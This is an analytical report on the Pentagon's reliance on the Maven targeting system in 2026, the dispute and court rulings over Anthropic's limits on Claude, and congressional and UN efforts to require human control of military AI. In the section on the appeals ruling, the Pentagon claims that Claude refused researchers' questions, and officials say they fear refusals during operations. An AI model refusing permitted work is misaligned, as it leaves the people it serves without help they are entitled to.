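Pentagon experiments often depend on money that officials must find again each year, and they end if nobody does. A "program of record" has its own budget line and funding planned years ahead, so it continues unless someone acts to end it. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September. He wanted to make "AI-enabled decision-making" the "cornerstone" of the Pentagon's strategy, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that his memo promised "stable funding".

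Feinberg also moved oversight of Maven from NGA to the Pentagon's AI office and put the Army in charge of future contracts with Palantir. The Pentagon had awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million in 2024 and raised the limit to $1.3 billion in May 2025, though actual spending may be lower.

Training also ties an organisation to a system. In 2024 Palantir's technology chief told a House committee that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026, before the war with Iran, and more than 100,000 by September. These totals don't show how many people use Maven every day. If switching to another system took only two days of retraining per person, 100,000 users would need 200,000 working days, or about 900 years of one person's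 work.

Maven is becoming harder to remove as it replaces older tools. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, Defense One reports. An office that has cancelled its old licences and lost the people who maintained the old programs can't go back to those programs just by switching Maven off. The Pentagon is also extending Maven to logistics, unit readiness and budget data, so removing it would soon disrupt offices that have no part in choosing targets.

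Data is the hardest part to move. A new system could probably import a list of vehicles and coordinates from Maven without much trouble. The links between Maven's entries would be harder to transfer, as would the rules on who may see them. Stanley would rather pay for a licence than own the software. Licensing saves the Pentagon from developing the software itself but leaves it dependent on the company that does.

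People also keep software because they like it. Mazol said that everybody wants Maven once they see what it can do, and he may be right. But users who are trapped renew their licences too, so growth alone doesn't show why users stay.

The US health department offers a civilian comparison. It gave its staff Claude, Anthropic's language model, in December 2025. Less than a year later it planned to buy more without open competition, saying that only Claude met its needs, including chat, drafting and data analysis. In FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman reads this as an apparent admission of dependence and questions whether such general services need one particular supplier. The Food and Drug Administration, part of the same department, had already begun moving its chatbot from Claude to Google's Gemini,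 so switching was evidently possible, though it took effort that the rest of the department preferred to avoid.

### What objectors asked for and what they got

The table sorts the main objections by their effect up to late November 2026. It also includes late budgets, which slowed AI down but were not objections to it.

| Who | What they wanted | Effect | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google employees, 2018 | Google to leave Project Maven | Changed the supplier | The project |
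| Anthropic, 2026 | No use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans | Changed the supplier | Maven, with other models |
| Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026 | Human supervision, a way to stop each system, and records | Would limit delegation if it became law | Existing Pentagon policy |
| The United States and China, 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Limits delegation for one decision, by promise only | AI in warning and planning |
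| Around 100 states at UN talks, 2026 | Regulation of weapons with little or no human oversight | No visible effect beyond more talks | National weapons programmes |
| Congress, through late budgets | Agreement on spending | Delay | Programmes that already had money |

None of these stopped a system. The closest precedent is the cancellation of the ground barrier in Vietnam in 1969.

### Google's employees and Project Maven

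Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to label objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the software. In spring 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and to promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

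The employees got what they had asked for on Maven. But they had leverage only over Google, which needed to keep its engineers, and the Pentagon could use another contractor. Palantir took over the work and built the command software that the armed forces now use.

Google's position did not last either. It won a share of the Pentagon's cloud contract in 2022 and dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Google was among eight companies whose AI the Pentagon agreed in May 2026 to use in classified systems.

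It is unclear how much time the project lost. The protest may also have made other companies more careful about what they agreed to, but there is little evidence since 2018 that they accepted less military work as a result.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic, by contrast, wanted to work with the armed forces. The company says that in June 2024 it became the first to put frontier AI models on classified US government networks. In July 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

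In contract talks in early 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It objected to the surveillance on the grounds of fundamental rights, and argued that today's models are not reliable enough for such weapons and would endanger American troops as well as civilians.

The Pentagon answered that a private supplier should not dictate how the armed forces use a technology they have bought, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. This argument has some force, because voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but have no say over a company's terms of service. But a maker may know better than its customer where its product fails. Limiting use to what is "lawful" also rules out less than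 it seems to, since the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop.

Neither exception required the Pentagon to take Claude out of Maven, where people approved the strikes. Of the four levels of delegation, Anthropic accepted those in which software advises or drafts for approval, but it refused to let Claude run weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Few other objectors accepted decision support while opposing the removal of human approval.

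On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude and announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies linked to hostile countries. The United States attacked Iran the next day. On 3 March Hegseth formally made the designation, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of all Anthropic products within 180 days.

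### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. The law before her concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found that Anthropic's open insistence on contract terms was neither. She also found that the government had punished the company for criticising it. As evidence, she cited Hegseth's proposal, made days before the designation, to compel Anthropic by law to supply its technology. That would have treated the company as essential to national security, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports.

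The government had also tried to bar defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside military work. It conceded in court that no statute allowed this, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*. But Lin left the Pentagon free to choose its own AI supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic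 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The dissenting judge thought that this law required a malicious motive too.

To illustrate the danger, the Pentagon told the appeals court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that officials feared deaths if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. Testers can look for such refusals before they install a model, but they can't try every question a staff might ask in a war. Lin had found that Anthropic had no back door into models already installed in national security systems, and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

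The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because other AI companies also train their models to refuse some requests. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

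The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not bring Claude back to Maven if the Pentagon preferred another supplier. The courts have been considering how far the government may go in punishing a company, and neither has decided whether a machine may attack without human approval.

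### Taking Claude out of Maven

The removal tested how hard it was to replace one part of Maven. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other suppliers and that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael was defending his department's decision, and he gave no test results.

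His account of the timing conflicts with other testimony. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several people familiar with the matter said Claude was still in use the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which carries the BBC's report, also quotes Lauren Kahn, the CSET researcher and former defence official. She said the delay showed that such models are "not just plug and play".

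If the Pentagon's October statement is right, the change took a little over seven months, in wartime and against a six-month deadline. Staff kept using a product that their own department had called a security risk, which is evidence of lock-in, but the fact that the Pentagon eventually removed Claude suggests that lock-in has limits. The language model was probably one of the easier parts to replace. Palantir's software holds the data, the map and the links to other systems, and replacing all of that would take much longer.

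The dispute also weakened the next supplier's bargaining position. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it, and the Pentagon now wants several. Suppose that each of the eight companies approved in May had a 50 per cent chance of refusing some use of its models, independently of the others. The chance that all eight would refuse is

0.5⁸ ≈ 0.4 per cent

If the companies' employees campaigned jointly, the refusals would be less independent of one another and that figure would rise. But the companies compete for the same contracts, and each can see what Anthropic lost by refusing.

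Anthropic kept its other government customers after the Pentagon blacklisted it. According to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, the company announced a 40 per cent discount for federal, state and local agencies on 27 October, and says that about 500 government organisations now use Claude. A company with customers elsewhere can afford to refuse the Pentagon, but its refusal doesn't limit what the Pentagon does with other companies' models.

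### Rules that Congress has yet to pass

Congress can bind every supplier at once, but so far the main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, and in 2026 the White House told it to review and update the directive.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put the same standard into its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act and explained what it should mean. Under the draft, systems would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene or shut them down. They would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*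 (2026) notes that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

On their face, these rules would forbid weapons that give people no chance to intervene but allow weapons that act unless someone stops them, so human approval would not be compulsory. A drone that loses its radio link after launch would be a hard case, because its operator could no longer stop it. The requirement to keep records might matter more for headquarters, for instance when investigators examine a strike like the one at Minab.

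The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill.

Several Democrats introduced bills, including Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act. The committee mostly followed a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and its version was less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), the committee also adopted much of a bill from Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted people to keep authority over lethal force.

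The committee's Republican majority accepted these rules, but Senate Democrats then blocked the bill that contained them to protest the war with Iran. A vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that both versions expire if Congress has not agreed on a final act by 3 January 2027. Negotiators were still working in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

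The rules could return even if the bill dies. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed, who helped write the text, is in line to lead the Senate committee. But overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. By mid-November the Democrats and their allies had secured at least 255 House seats and 55 Senate seats, so they would need dozens of Republicans to impose limits that the president opposed.

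Passing a law may not be enough either. According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, the Trump administration has refused to follow some directions in the defence act for fiscal 2026, or denied that Congress has the power to give them. Congress can respond by withholding money, holding hearings or, in extreme cases, impeaching officials.

Checks inside the Pentagon have meanwhile weakened. According to Bloomberg's account of the Minab investigation, the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. The Senate draft would make the department's operational testing office responsible for showing that these systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

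### Delays caused by late budgets

Congress has slowed military AI most visibly by failing to agree on budgets. In October 2022 the Pentagon wanted to move parts of Project Maven to its new AI office, but Congress had passed only a stopgap law with no money for the move. Demarest (2022) reports in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that a senior official called this "the one thing" that had prevented the whole transition. A late budget also held up the next phase of JADC2 in 2024.

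The same thing was happening in autumn 2026, when a stopgap law funded the Pentagon until 11 December and generally barred it from starting new programmes. Maven already has money and can presumably carry on, while a competitor that needs its first budget has to wait. Such a delay can therefore strengthen lock-in. The risk of a stopgap lasting the whole year has risen since the election, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

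Congress could do more to slow AI by refusing to pay for secure computers. Mazol called computing power one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because it can't train models on secret data in commercial data centres. The administration has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, as part of a separate $350 billion package described in MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The House has allowed for only $60 billion of that package. If the $60 billion also had to cover drones, missile defence and munitions factories, the Pentagon would probably get far fewer data centres.

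These delays show that the spread of military AI depends on votes that can go either way, but not that Congress has tried to change its direction. Members were mostly arguing about total spending and the war with Iran, and a stopgap law slows safety work that needs new money as much as targeting software. Congress's auditors objected more deliberately, criticising the Army's planning for NGC2, but the Army kept buying it.

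### Statements and votes between governments

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate draft would write a version of this limit on delegation into American law. Each country has to trust the other to observe the limit, because neither can inspect the other's nuclear command. The statement may also have changed little, since two governments that fear a mistaken launch more than a slow one would keep human approval anyway.

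Agreement has been harder to reach on ordinary weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 of the UN General Assembly's 193 members voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. Such resolutions aren't binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted countries to conclude a binding treaty before the end of 2026.

A week-long UN conference on conventional weapons ended on 21 November with an agreement only to hold more talks on possible rules within two years. Around 100 countries supported regulating weapons with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. According to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the campaigner Beatrice Fihn complained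 of "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

Two years is a long time in a field where the number of Maven users doubled in about eight months. The talks concern weapons, so even a strict treaty might not cover an automated headquarters.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. The agreement to talk does not limit any system, but the talks could be useful even without a treaty because each country wants to know what the other's software would do in a crisis.
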